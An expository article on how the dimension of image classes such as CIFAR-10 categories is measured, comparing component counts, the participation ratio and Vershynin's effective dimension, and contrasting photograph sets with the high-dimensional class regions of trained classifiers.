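# The dimension of image classes: data estimates and the class regions of trained networks

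## Images as points, and two different sets called a class

The dimension of an image class measures how many independent ways the images sharing one label, such as "cat", can vary. A digital image is a list of pixel values, so machine learning researchers treat it as a point in a space with one axis for each value. A class is then a set of points whose shape they can measure. The shape matters partly because, if a class varies in only a few ways, a computer should be able to learn it from a modest number of examples, even when each example has thousands of pixel values. The shape may also help to explain adversarial examples, which are images changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a neural network give the wrong label.

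### Pixel space

Much of the measuring uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. *The CIFAR-10 dataset* (Krizhevsky) describes 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplane and truck. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. The data files store these in a fixed order (1,024 red values, then the green, then the blue), each as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually rescale the values to lie between 0 and 1, so each image is a point in a cube with 3,072 axes and sides of length 1. The number of axes is called the ambient dimension, written D. For ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, D is 150,528 at the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels.

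Distance in this cube is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences in pixel values. An all-black image and an all-white one are at opposite corners, about 55.4 apart. Two images of random static are about 22.6 apart. This distance compares images pixel by pixel, regardless of what they show, so shifting a photograph of a zebra sideways by one pixel can move it a long way through the cube.

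Each CIFAR-10 class has 6,000 images, 5,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. The 5,000 training images labeled "cat" form a cloud of points, and a finite cloud like this is called a *class image set*.

### The covariance spectrum

The usual first description of a cloud is how far it spreads in each direction. Images of only two pixels show the method, because a sheet of graph paper can hold their whole space. Suppose a class consists of four such images, with pixel values (0.2, 0.2), (0.8, 0.8), (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4). Their average is (0.5, 0.5). The covariance matrix describes the scatter around that average. For N images x₁ to x_N with average x̄, it is

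C = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ

Each diagonal entry is the variance of one pixel, its mean squared deviation from its average. Each off-diagonal entry measures how much two pixels vary together. Here both pixels have variance 0.05 and the off-diagonal entry is 0.04, so when one pixel is bright, the other usually is too.

The pattern is easier to see if we rotate the axes. The variance is 0.09 along the diagonal of the graph paper, where both pixels brighten together, and 0.01 at right angles to it, where one pixel brightens as the other darkens. These two directions are the principal components of the cloud, and the variances along them are the eigenvalues of C. The list of eigenvalues, largest first, is the *covariance spectrum*, here 0.09 and 0.01. Rotating the axes leaves the total variance at 0.10, the sum of the two pixel variances, but 90% of it now lies along one axis.

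For a CIFAR-10 class, the matrix is 3,072 by 3,072 and the spectrum has 3,072 entries, but the arithmetic is otherwise the same. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, as the two pixels above did, so a few components account for a large share of the variance and many others account for very little.

### Degrees of freedom and the manifold hypothesis

In everyday speech, dimension is the number of independent values needed to fix a position, such as one for a train on a track or two for a ship at sea. Counting dimensions by variance can give a different answer. Points spaced evenly around a circle in a plane have two equal covariance eigenvalues, because the circle is as wide as it is tall, but a single angle identifies any of them.

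The same thing happens with photographs. *Statistical exploration of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2022) uses greyscale pictures of a car taken at five-degree steps around a full turn, with 110,592 pixel values in each. Only the camera angle changes, so the pictures lie on a closed loop with one degree of freedom. The loop bends through more than 20 straight directions of pixel space, since the first 20 principal components carry only 91.5% of the variance. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) includes a similar test case, 698 pictures of a face at 64 by 64 pixels with three degrees of freedom, two for camera position and one for lighting.

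A manifold is a smooth curve, surface or higher-dimensional analogue. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux define a d-dimensional manifold as one in which every point has a neighbourhood where d coordinates are enough to locate any other point. The number d is the intrinsic dimension. A helix in a room has intrinsic dimension 1 and ambient dimension 3. Other definitions of dimension, some of them designed for fractals, all give the same d on a manifold. A finite set of photographs is not a manifold, so anyone who estimates its intrinsic dimension is treating it as a sample and inferring the dimension of a larger set, all the photographs that might have been taken.

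The manifold hypothesis is the conjecture that this larger set has a low intrinsic dimension, meaning that photographs lie on or near a manifold with far fewer dimensions than pixel space. It involves no neural network. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (2013) attributes such structure to physical laws, which limit what data can look like, and cites a study of image patches of 3 by 3 pixels. Each patch is a point in nine dimensions, but the patches lie close to a two-dimensional surface, the Klein bottle. The hypothesis is appealing partly because it would explain why learning from images works at all. The number of examples needed to learn a manifold grows exponentially with its intrinsic dimension, so if cat photographs had an intrinsic dimension of 3,072, then 5,000 of them would be far too few.

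Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, call the hypothesis controversial and repeat two standard arguments for it. The first is that every photograph has close neighbours, which can be made by slightly changing its brightness or contrast. The second is that randomly drawn pixels almost never form a picture. *The Mathematical Foundations of Manifold Learning* also makes the second argument, and adds that the pixel-by-pixel average of two photographs is not a photograph, so the set must be curved.

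The argument from random pixels is weaker than it looks, because a set can fill a tiny fraction of the cube and still have full dimension. One such set is the images whose pixel values all lie between 0.25 and 0.75. A random point of the CIFAR-10 cube has about a 1 in 10^925 chance of being in this set, yet all 3,072 values can still vary freely within that range. Real photographs may be partly like this. *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* (Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli, 2025) trains a network to estimate how probable an image is, using ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 greyscale pixels. It puts the number of plausible images at about 10^5,180 out of 10^9,860 possible ones, which is a tiny fraction but still a very large number.

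They also measured dimension around individual images by adding a little noise to an image and removing as much of it as the best possible denoiser can. The denoiser can remove noise that makes the image implausible but not noise that turns it into another plausible image, so the remaining error indicates how many directions lead to other plausible images. This number depended on the image and on the amount of noise. Small objects on blank backgrounds had few such directions, while densely textured scenes had nearly all 4,096, and both extremes occurred over a wide range of noise levels. Rounding of pixel values makes the estimates less reliable at the finest scales, but they also vary between images at coarser scales. A single dimension for "photographs" is therefore at best an average over neighbourhoods whose dimensions differ greatly.

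Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) propose a milder amendment in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*. They suggest that images lie on several separate manifolds of different dimensions, with the class labels as a rough guide to which is which. A single manifold has the same dimension everywhere, they point out, but there is no reason why a handwritten 8 should vary in exactly as many ways as a handwritten 1. As a test, they trained image generators of a type that cannot produce a set in disconnected pieces. On CIFAR-10, ten generators, one per class, scored 133.3 on a standard measure of image quality (lower is better). A single generator with the same computing budget scored 146.7, and ten generators trained on randomly assigned labels scored 154.7, so the gain came from the classes and not from having more generators. Their estimates of intrinsic dimension also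 differed from class to class in nearly every dataset. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) accepts this as evidence for the amended hypothesis.

The results give a good reason to measure one class at a time. It is less certain that each class is one connected piece. We can easily imagine deforming any handwritten 2 smoothly into any other, but this is less clear for CIFAR-10's automobiles, which include both sedans and SUVs.

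### Softmax confidence and the class region

Everything so far concerns photographs. A trained classifier brings in a different kind of set. A classifier is a function that takes any point of pixel space and returns one probability for each class. In a neural network the last layer produces a raw score z for each class, and the softmax function converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

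p(c | x) = exp(z_c) / Σₖ exp(z_k)

Here x is the image and c the class. With three classes and scores of 5, 2 and 1, the probabilities are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Scores of −10, −13 and −14 give the same probabilities, because only the differences between scores matter. A softmax confidence of 94% for "cat" therefore means that the cat score is well above the others, not that the image closely resembles a cat. The function also gives class probabilities at every point of the cube, including random static, and an ordinary classifier has no output for "none of these".

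The *class region* for c is the set of all inputs on which the network's confidence in c exceeds a chosen threshold p₀:

{x in [0,1]^D : p(c | x) > p₀}

Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, call this set a class manifold and mostly set the threshold at 50%, which guarantees that no other class has a higher probability. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, call it a perceptual manifold and use 90%. For a given network, the 90% region lies inside the 50% region.

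Standard networks often give CIFAR-10 test photographs a confidence of 95% or more, but networks trained to resist adversarial examples typically give 60–70% even when they are right. With a 90% threshold, a typical photograph of a cat therefore lies outside the cat region of such a network.

The word "manifold" in both names does not imply a thin sheet here. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) says that people in machine learning often abuse the term. Softmax confidence changes continuously as the pixels change, so if an image has a confidence of 93%, every image close enough to it is also above 90%, whichever of the 3,072 values one alters. Any non-empty class region therefore has all D dimensions in the strict sense of intrinsic dimension. A figure below D for such a region has to come from a looser measure of its extent.

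People call both the class image set and the class region "the class", but they are very different sets. The class image set for "cat" is a list of 5,000 photographs that people labelled, and it doesn't depend on any network. The class region is infinite and depends on one particular network and one threshold, so retraining the network changes it. Neither set contains the other. Photographs that the network gets wrong, or gets right with too little confidence, are in the image set but outside the region. The region also contains images that look like static to a person, which Salvatore and colleagues made by starting from random static and adjusting the pixels until a standard network's confidence in a class passed 90%.

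Fort and colleagues reported dimensions for both sets, using different measures for each. For the photographs of a single CIFAR-10 class, they obtained a dimension of about 98, 260 or 4.5, depending on the measure. For the region that a network trained on those photographs assigns to the class, they obtained 3,000 or more out of 3,072.

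## Component counts and the participation ratio

Two of the three figures for the photographs of a CIFAR-10 class, 98 and 260, summarise the class's covariance spectrum, the list of variances along the principal components. Any single-number summary must weight some of the 3,072 variances more than others, and different weightings give very different results for the same photographs.

Only the relative sizes of the entries matter here. If λ₁ to λ_D are the eigenvalues, largest first, the share of the total variance along component i is

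pᵢ = λᵢ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)

and the shares add up to 1. The four two-pixel images in the previous section had eigenvalues 0.09 and 0.01, so their shares are 0.9 and 0.1. Doubling the contrast of every image multiplies each eigenvalue by four and leaves the shares alone. None of the measures below therefore depends on whether pixel values run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255.

### Counting components

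The *component count* is the smallest number of leading components whose shares add up to at least a chosen threshold f. The two-pixel class has a count of 1 at a threshold of 90% and a count of 2 at 95%. Storing only each image's coordinates along those leading components loses at most a fraction 1 − f of the variance.

The data do not determine the threshold. Fort and colleagues used 90% for CIFAR-10, while *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity*, a study of people controlling a computer through electrodes in the brain, uses 80%. The choice greatly affects the count. For a sample of galaxy pictures with 4,096 pixels each, the textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) reports that it takes 23 components to reach 80% of the variance, 129 to reach 90% and 356 to reach 95%, so the estimated dimension is 15 times as high at the 95% threshold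 as at the 80% threshold.

An invented spectrum shows how this happens. Suppose that, of 3,072 directions, one holds 30% of the variance, the next 97 share 60% equally, and the remaining 2,974 share the last 10% equally. The 90% count is 1 + 97 = 98. The 80% count is 82, but the 95% count is 1,585, because each direction in the tail contributes only about 0.003% and another 5% takes 1,487 of them. Real spectra fall smoothly instead of in steps, but they also have long tails, and the last few percent of the variance always take the most components.

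### The participation ratio

The *participation ratio* (PR) avoids the threshold. It is the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares:

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ² = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

The second form, which *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* uses as its definition, is easier to work with. For the two-pixel class, the PR is 1 / (0.81 + 0.01) = 1.22. If k directions have equal shares and the others have none, each share is 1/k, the squares add up to 1/k, and the PR is k. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, call the PR a softer count of the non-zero eigenvalues. If a set varies equally in 50 directions and we add a tiny amount of variation in a 51st, its rank (the number of non-zero eigenvalues) rises from 50 to 51, but its PR barely changes.

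Suppose we choose a direction at random, with probability equal to its share of the variance, pᵢ. The average share of the chosen direction is then Σ pᵢ², and the PR is one divided by that average. In the invented spectrum, the top direction holds 30% of the variance and contributes 0.3², or 9 percentage points, to the average. The 97 middle directions together add 0.37 points, and the 2,974 tail directions add 0.0003. The average share is therefore about 9.4%, and the PR is about 10.7, even though the 90% count is 98.

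The participation ratio (PR) also describes the angles between pairs of images. Subtracting the class average from two randomly chosen images in the class gives two arrows that start at the average. Their average squared inner product is Σ λᵢ², and the average squared length of each is Σ λᵢ. If all the images are equally far from the class average, the average squared cosine of the angle between the arrows is therefore 1/PR. A PR of 10 corresponds to a typical cosine of about ±0.32, an angle of roughly 72 or 108 degrees. For random static, which has a PR of 3,072, the typical cosine is about ±0.018, so the arrows are almost exactly at right angles.

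Fort and colleagues took the participation ratio (PR) from neuroscience. Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017), in *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*, used it to measure how many dimensions the activity of a monkey's motor cortex explores, with one axis for each recorded neuron. Surya Ganguli is an author of that paper and of both image studies, by Fort and colleagues (2022) and Salvatore and colleagues (2026). Chun and colleagues cite an earlier use of the ratio, from 2010, and repeat a rule of thumb from the 2017 paper: if the PR is 10, the 10 largest components typically hold 70–80% of the variance. The rule depends on the shape of the spectrum, and in the invented spectrum the 11 largest components hold only 36%.

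### One family of dimensions

The rank, the PR and some other summaries are all cases of one formula with an adjustable exponent a:

d_a = (Σ pᵢᵃ)^(1/(1−a))

The sum runs over the non-zero shares. At a = 0 every term is 1, so d₀ is the rank. At a = 2 the formula gives the PR. At a = 1 the outer exponent is infinite, so d₁ is defined as the limit, exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), which is the exponential of the entropy. As a grows without bound, the largest share p₁ dominates the sum and d_a approaches 1/p₁. This limit is the *effective rank*, the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest one. The next section uses it as the effective dimension of an ellipsoid.

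The table gives these values for three spectra.

| Spectrum | Rank (a = 0) | Exponential of entropy (a = 1) | PR (a = 2) | Effective rank (a = ∞) | 90% count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-pixel class (0.9 and 0.1) | 2 | 1.38 | 1.22 | 1.11 | 1 |
| Invented spectrum (30%, 60%, 10%) | 3,072 | 85 | 10.7 | 3.3 | 98 |
| 3,072 equal shares | 3,072 | 3,072 | 3,072 | 3,072 | 2,765 |

In every row the values fall, or stay level, as a rises, and this holds for any spectrum. To see why, rewrite the formula as

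d_a = 1 / M, where M = (Σ pᵢ · pᵢ^(a−1))^(1/(a−1))

M is a weighted power mean of the shares with exponent a − 1, in which each share's weight is the share itself. It is the harmonic mean when a = 0, the geometric mean when a = 1, the ordinary mean when a = 2 and the maximum when a is infinite. For the invented spectrum these averages are 0.033%, 1.2%, 9.4% and 30%. A higher exponent gives the large shares more influence, and by Jensen's inequality a power mean never falls when its exponent rises. The reciprocal of M, d_a, therefore never rises as a increases. The values of d_a are all equal only when all the non-zero shares are equal, and the more they differ, the more uneven the spectrum.

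These values are all correct, but they measure different things. The invented spectrum has 3,072 directions in which images can differ, but only about three if we measure everything against the longest one. The component count is useful for compressing the images, while the PR is more useful for knowing how alike two random images tend to be. A figure for the dimension of an image class means little unless we know which measure it uses.

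The component count is not a member of the family, but it does limit the PR. Suppose that k components together hold a share f of the variance. Their average share is f/k. The squares of k numbers with a fixed total have the smallest possible sum when the numbers are all equal, so the squares of these k shares add up to at least k × (f/k)² = f²/k. The other components can only increase the sum. Therefore Σ pᵢ² is at least f²/k, and

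PR ≤ k / f²

For the galaxy pictures, 23 components hold 80% of the variance, so the PR is at most 23 / 0.8², or about 36. The counts at 90% and 95% give weaker upper limits of 159 and 394.

### The values for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

For the individual classes of CIFAR-10, Fort and colleagues report a 90% count of 98 ± 20 and a PR of 260 ± 30. Salvatore and colleagues report a PR of about 10 for the same classes, with 10 for cats and 11 for trucks. They also report a PR of about 20 both for a class of ImageNet photographs and for scenes such as bedrooms from LSUN, another photograph collection. The ImageNet and LSUN images have 150,528 pixel values, 49 times as many as CIFAR-10 images, but their PR is only about twice as high.

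A likely reason for the small increase is that the components with the most variance are coarse patterns, which look much the same at any resolution. *A Tour of Visualization Techniques for Computer Vision Datasets* (2022) analyzes photographs cropped to a single object and shrunk to 40 by 40 pixels. The first component separates dark pictures from bright ones and holds about 24% of the variance. The first five, all coarse patterns, hold about 40%. The first component alone limits the PR of that collection to 1 / 0.24², or about 17, however many fine details the pictures contain.

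The two PR values for CIFAR-10 classes differ by a factor of 26, and the limit above casts doubt on the larger one, 260. If 98 components hold 90% of the variance of a class, its PR is at most 98 / 0.81 = 121. Even with 118 components, the upper end of the reported spread, the limit is 146. A PR of 260 would need a 90% count of at least 211, which exceeds 98 by more than five times the reported spread. The figures of 98 and 260 therefore cannot both be correct for the same covariance matrix, if the PR has its standard definition.

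Other evidence also goes against a PR of 260. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reports that the first 16 components of the CIFAR-10 training images hold about 72% of the variance, so the PR of the whole collection is at most about 31. This limit is for all ten classes pooled and does not strictly apply to any one class, but it seems unlikely that single classes would have a PR eight times as high. A PR of about 10 fits all the evidence here. It implies that the largest component of a class holds between 10% and 32% of the variance, since the PR always lies between 1/p₁ and 1/p₁².

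How the 260 came about is a matter of conjecture, because the appendix by Fort and colleagues gives no formula and refers the reader to the 2017 neuroscience paper. One possibility is that the calculation used singular values in place of eigenvalues. Software for principal component analysis often works on the table of images directly and returns its singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. Someone who puts these into the PR formula without squaring them gets

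(Σ √λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ = (Σ √pᵢ)²

This is the member of the family with a = 1/2. It always lies between the exponential of the entropy and the rank, so it is larger than the PR, and the limit k/f² does not apply to it. For the invented spectrum it is 646, which is too high, but the invented tail is unrealistically flat. If we move nine tenths of the tail's variance into its first 560 directions, the result falls to 408, while the 90% count stays at 98 and the PR at 10.7. A steeper tail would lower the result further, so one spectrum could well give 98, 260 and 10 for the three calculations. Preparing the images differently for one of the calculations could also explain the discrepancy.

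The mismatch changes the size of the contrast between photographs and networks but doesn't remove it, because 10 and 260 are both far below the 3,000 or more dimensions that Fort and colleagues found for class regions. The lower figure is the better one to use for the PR of a CIFAR-10 class.

### Curved sets and small variances

The count and the PR both describe how a cloud spreads along straight directions, so they can be far too high for a set that curves. An extreme example is the set of 32 by 32 greyscale images that are black except for one white pixel. There are 1,024 such images, and the set has two degrees of freedom, the row and the column of the white pixel. Any two of the images differ in exactly two pixels, so they are √2 apart however far apart their white pixels are. Because all the distances are equal, the 1,024 points spread equally in 1,023 directions, the most they can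 span. Each non-zero share is therefore 1/1,023. The rank, the PR and the effective rank are all 1,023, and the 90% count is 921.

Gao and colleagues proved a theorem that explains how far a set can depart from its degrees of freedom in this way. They considered the activity of many neurons while a monkey reaches for a target. If the reach takes a time T, and the activity needs a time τ to change appreciably, then the path can turn in a new direction only about T/τ times. The number of dimensions it explores is at most proportional to T/τ. When the monkey can reach at any angle, there is a second parameter, with a range of 2π and a correlation length Δ, the change of angle over which the activity becomes appreciably different. The limits for the two parameters multiply. For reaching in all directions the theorem gives

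PR ≤ 4 × (T/τ) × (1/Δ)

and the PR also cannot exceed the number of recorded neurons. They tested this on recordings from two monkeys. The reaches took about 600 milliseconds. In one monkey τ was 126 milliseconds and Δ was 1.82 radians, so the limit was 10.5, and the measured PR was 7.1 from 109 neurons. In the other the limit was 8.6, and the measured PR was 4.6 from 42 neurons. When they discarded a third or two thirds of the first monkey's neurons, or half of the second's, the dimension of segments of the data barely changed. The number of neurons was not what held it down.

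The same reasoning applies to the white pixel. Its row and column each have a range of 32, and the image changes completely when the pixel moves by one place, so the number of dimensions can be of the order of 32 × 32. If we replace the pixel with a soft blob about eight pixels wide, the image changes more slowly as the blob moves, and the number should fall to the order of 4 × 4, apart from a constant factor. The set still has two degrees of freedom, but a linear measure reflects the number of clearly different images in the set, which grows as the moving details get finer. The rotating car in the previous section is a milder case, with one degree of freedom and more than 20 principal components.

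The PR can also be too low. A solid ellipsoid with the invented covariance spectrum has an intrinsic dimension of 3,072, because a point inside it can move in all 3,072 directions, but its PR is 10.7. The PR is therefore no guide to the intrinsic dimension unless we already know something about the shape of the set. For example, a solid ball and a curve that winds through the same volume can have the same covariance matrix, and so the same PR.

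The PR also depends on the scale of each direction. Researchers sometimes *whiten* images before training a network on them, rescaling every principal component to the same variance. Whitening 5,000 photographs of cats raises their PR from about 10 to 3,072, provided that every component has some variance. Whitening is reversible, and the photographs still show the same cats. The PR of 10 is specific to ordinary pixel distance, and a different distance gives a different PR.

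A direction with a small share of the variance can still be important, so a PR of 10 doesn't mean that ten numbers are enough to recognise a cat. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* projected the CIFAR-10 images onto selected groups of principal components and trained networks on the result. Some directions with very little variance were useful for telling the classes apart, although the images differ so little along them that slight changes to the pixels can hide the differences. A standard network trained on only the first 16 components, which have the most variance, could still learn the labels of at least 99% of the training images, but this shows only that the projected images remain distinct enough to memorise.

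*Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* gives a similar warning about its galaxy images. The method finds only directions of large variance, so the images' high redundancy is not evidence that only a few physical processes shape galaxies.

### Too few images, and noise

All of these calculations use a finite number of images, and this pushes the PR down. The effect is easiest to see with random static, where the right answer is the full 3,072. Suppose that every pixel value varies independently with variance 1, and that we have N images with D pixel values each. As explained above, Σ λᵢ² is the average squared inner product of two images. For two separate images of static this average is D. For the sample covariance matrix, however, the sum of the squared eigenvalues is an average over all N² pairs, and N of them pair an image with itself. The inner product of an image with itself is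 its squared length, about D, and its square is about D². These self-pairs make up a fraction 1/N of the total and add about D²/N to the average. The sum of squares comes out as D + D²/N, and the result is

PR ≈ D² / (D + D²/N) = DN / (D + N)

With D = 3,072 and N = 5,000, the size of a CIFAR-10 training class, the self-pairs add 1,887 to the denominator, whose correct value is 3,072, and the PR comes out at about 1,900. It would be 430 with 500 images, 2,894 with 50,000, and 3,063 with a million. The last figure is very close to the roughly 3,060 that Salvatore and colleagues report for the class regions of a standard network, using up to a million samples.

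Chun and colleagues give a more general version. They had neuroscience in mind, where researchers record some of an animal's neurons while showing it some of all possible images, so that both are samples. With P images and Q neurons, and a true dimension of γ, the measured PR follows approximately

1/PR ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/γ

They compare it to the law for electrical resistors in parallel, in which the smallest resistor has the most influence. The formula assumes that overall response size is similar across images and across neurons, and that P, Q and γ are large. For photographs we have every pixel, so the 1/Q term drops out and only the number of images matters.

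The PR estimates for natural images are therefore fairly reliable. If the true PR of a CIFAR-10 class is 10, a sample of 5,000 images lowers the measured value by about 0.02. Photographs differ in contrast more than the formula assumes, but the correction would have to be many times larger to matter. Salvatore and colleagues also measured directly how the PR grows with sample size and found that it had levelled off for natural images, so the low PR of photographs is not a result of having too few of them. The bias becomes serious when the true PR is comparable to the number of images, as it is for static.

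The PR is a ratio of two averages over pairs of images, and it is biased because some pairs contain the same image twice. Chun and colleagues correct for this by leaving those pairs out. In the example with static, the average over the remaining pairs and the corrected PR are both 3,072. The full method also subtracts the average image, which is itself estimated from the sample. Doing this without bias involves products of up to four different images, so the method needs at least four. When the neurons are a sample too, the calculation also leaves out terms that use the same neuron twice. A small bias remains because the ratio of two unbiased estimates is not itself unbiased.

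They tested this on artificial data with a true dimension of 50. With 200 inputs and 100 neurons, the formula above predicts an uncorrected PR of only about 29. The corrected estimate recovered 50 over a wide range of sample sizes. They then applied it to four sets of brain recordings from mice, macaques and people looking at natural images. The true dimension is unknown there, so they checked whether the estimate stayed the same as they removed data, and the corrected estimate was the most stable. They also tested it on the language model Llama 3, using 483 sentences in each of nine languages. All 4,096 units of a layer were available, just as all the pixels of a photograph are, and correcting only for the sampling of sentences worked as well as correcting for the sampling of both sentences and units.

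Noise has the opposite effect. It adds variance in every direction, including those in which the images hardly vary, and this evens out the spectrum. Adding noise with a tenth of the images' variance to images with the invented spectrum raises the PR from 10.7 to 12.9. If the noise has as much variance as the images, the PR rises to 42.

The 90% count is far more sensitive. With the smaller amount of static it rises from 98 to 1,410, because the tail now holds more than 10% of the variance and many of its components are needed to reach 90%. The invented spectrum exaggerates this effect because its tail is flat and begins exactly at the threshold, but any count at a high threshold depends on the part of the spectrum that noise affects most.

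Chun and colleagues can remove this effect when they have two recordings of the same neurons responding to the same images. They multiply values from the first recording by values from the second. The noise is independent between recordings, so its contribution averages out and the shared response remains. CIFAR-10 has only one copy of each photograph, so this method can't separate camera noise from fine texture in the scene. Any camera noise makes the reported PR of about 10 slightly too high, and it may have raised the count of 98 by considerably more.

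## Vershynin's effective dimension

Fort and colleagues' lowest dimension estimate for the photographs of a CIFAR-10 class, 4.5, uses a measure from Roman Vershynin's textbook *High-Dimensional Probability*. The measure compares the set's width in a typical direction with its greatest length. It therefore depends only on the set's outline, unlike the component count and the participation ratio, which depend on how the images scatter around their average.

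In the first edition of the textbook, which Fort and colleagues cite, Vershynin (2020 text) calls the measure the *stable dimension* and remarks that the notion seems to be new. In the second edition, Vershynin (2025 text) calls it the *effective dimension*, the name Fort and colleagues use. The formula is the same in both editions.

### Why the ordinary dimension is brittle

In linear algebra, the dimension of a set is the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains it, such as a line or a plane. Suppose we have 5,000 plain grey images that differ only in brightness. They all lie on the line from the black corner of the pixel cube to the white corner, so the set has dimension 1. If we change one pixel value in one image by a thousandth, that image leaves the line and the dimension rises to 2. If we change a different pixel value in each of 3,071 images by the same amount, the dimension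 rises to 3,072, although nobody could see the difference between the original set and this one.

Real photographs contain many small irregularities, so the linear dimension of a class's set of images is usually as high as the number of images and pixels allows. Vershynin wanted a measure that changes only slightly when the points move slightly. For the grey images, his measure is 1 before the changes and within 0.001 of 1 after them.

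### Width in a random direction

A set's width in a given direction is the distance between two parallel walls that are at right angles to that direction and touch the set from opposite sides. A long thin set is wide in a few directions and narrow in most.

To choose a direction at random, we draw a vector g of D independent normal numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1. All directions are equally likely, and the length of g is close to √D, about 55.4 for CIFAR-10. The largest value of g·(x − y) over all pairs of points x and y in a set T is the width of T in the direction of g, multiplied by the length of g. The *Gaussian width* of T is half the average of this largest value:

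w(T) = ½ E sup g·(x − y) = E sup g·x

Here E means the average over random draws of g, and sup means the largest value over the points of T. The two forms are equal because g and −g are equally likely. The effective dimension compares the squared width with the squared diameter, diam(T), which is the largest distance between two points of T:

d(T) = E sup (g·(x − y))² / diam(T)²

For a fixed pair of points, the average of (g·(x − y))² is the squared distance between them, so the denominator is the value the numerator would have if T contained only its two most distant points. If we project T onto a line in a random direction, the effective dimension is the average squared length of its shadow divided by the average squared length of the shadow of the segment joining those two points. A set of two images has an effective dimension of 1, and no set with at least two points has less.

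To estimate the effective dimension of a class of photographs, we take the inner product of each image with a random Gaussian vector g, subtract the smallest result from the largest, and square the difference. We average the squared differences over a few thousand draws of g and divide by the largest squared distance between any two images.

Both editions also give a shorter expression, w(T)²/diam(T)², which is equivalent up to a constant factor, but that factor matters when comparing actual numbers. A solid ball in D dimensions has an effective dimension of exactly D, while the shorter expression gives about D/4 because the definition of w(T) includes a factor of ½. In general, d(T) lies between 4w(T)²/diam(T)² and that value plus 1. Earlier, in *Estimation in High Dimensions* (2014), Vershynin defined the width without the ½ and, for sets inside a ball of radius 1, called its square the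 "effective dimension".

### Balls, ellipsoids and cubes

A ball's width in every direction equals its diameter. The squared width of a segment, averaged over all directions, is only 1/D of its squared length. The ball's mean squared width is therefore D times that of a segment as long as its diameter, so a ball in CIFAR-10's pixel space has an effective dimension of 3,072. A k-dimensional ball in a flat slice of the same space has an effective dimension of k, because only the k components of g along the slice affect its width.

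For an ellipsoid with semi-axes a₁ to a_D, longest first, the largest value of g·(x − y) is 2√(Σ aᵢ²gᵢ²). Each gᵢ² averages 1, so the numerator is 4 Σ aᵢ². The diameter is 2a₁, and therefore

d = Σ aᵢ² / a₁²

If the squared semi-axes are proportional to the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix, this is the effective rank. The first edition illustrates how smoothly the measure behaves with a ball of radius 1 in which one semi-axis shrinks from 1 to 0. When that semi-axis has length t, the effective dimension is D − 1 + t², so it falls gradually from D to D − 1. The linear dimension stays at D until the axis vanishes and then drops to D − 1.

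A set and its convex hull, which consists of all weighted averages of the set's points, have the same effective dimension because they have the same width and diameter. The hull of 5,000 photographs normally has all 3,072 dimensions, but its effective dimension is the same as that of the 5,000 separate points.

Solid bodies can therefore have very different effective dimensions, largely because they have different numbers of corners. The pixel cube has 2^3,072 corners, so some corner lies far out in almost any direction. The cross-polytope, the high-dimensional version of an octahedron, has only two corners on each axis, 6,144 in all. A random direction is nearly at right angles to all of them, so the body is narrow in that direction. *Four lectures on probabilistic methods for data science* (2016) describes the Gaussian width as a measure of the "bulk" of a set, which a few long spikes hardly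 affect.

| Set | Linear dimension | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Two images | 1 | 1 |
| Solid ball in CIFAR-10 pixel space | 3,072 | 3,072 |
| The whole CIFAR-10 pixel cube | 3,072 | 1,956 |
| Cross-polytope in the same space | 3,072 | about 14 |
| Ellipsoid with the invented spectrum | 3,072 | 3.3 |
| 1,024 greyscale images with one white pixel each | 1,023 | about 21 |

The images with one white pixel had a participation ratio of 1,023, but their effective dimension is about 50 times smaller.

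### The figure for CIFAR-10 classes

In an appendix, Fort and colleagues give an effective dimension of 4.5 ± 0.5 for individual CIFAR-10 classes. They cite Vershynin's book for the method but do not state the number of images or the steps of the calculation.

An ellipsoid has an effective dimension of 4.5 if its longest axis holds 1/4.5 of the variance, or 22%. The reported spread corresponds to shares between 20% and 25%. These shares are consistent with the participation ratio of about 10, which implies that the longest axis holds between 10% and 32% of the variance. They are also consistent with the 24% share that overall brightness had in the cropped photographs described earlier.

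A set of photographs is not a solid ellipsoid, so the agreement needs an explanation. If we draw 5,000 images from a normal distribution, the gap between the lowest and highest values in any direction averages about 7.4 standard deviations, and its square averages about 54 variances. The numerator of the effective dimension is then about 54 times the total variance. The diameter is at least the gap along the longest axis, so the denominator, the squared diameter, is at least about 54 times the largest eigenvalue. The factors of 54 cancel, so the effective dimension is at most about the effective rank. Photographs do not follow a normal distribution, but the same cancellation should roughly hold for them.

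This argument also helps settle which formula Fort and colleagues used. If they had used the shorter expression, w(T)²/diam(T)², the effective dimension by the full definition would be at least 18. The effective rank would also be about 18 or more, so the largest component could hold no more than about 6% of the variance. A participation ratio of 10 rules this out, so the figure of 4.5 is most likely the full effective dimension or the effective rank itself.

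### The ceiling for a finite set

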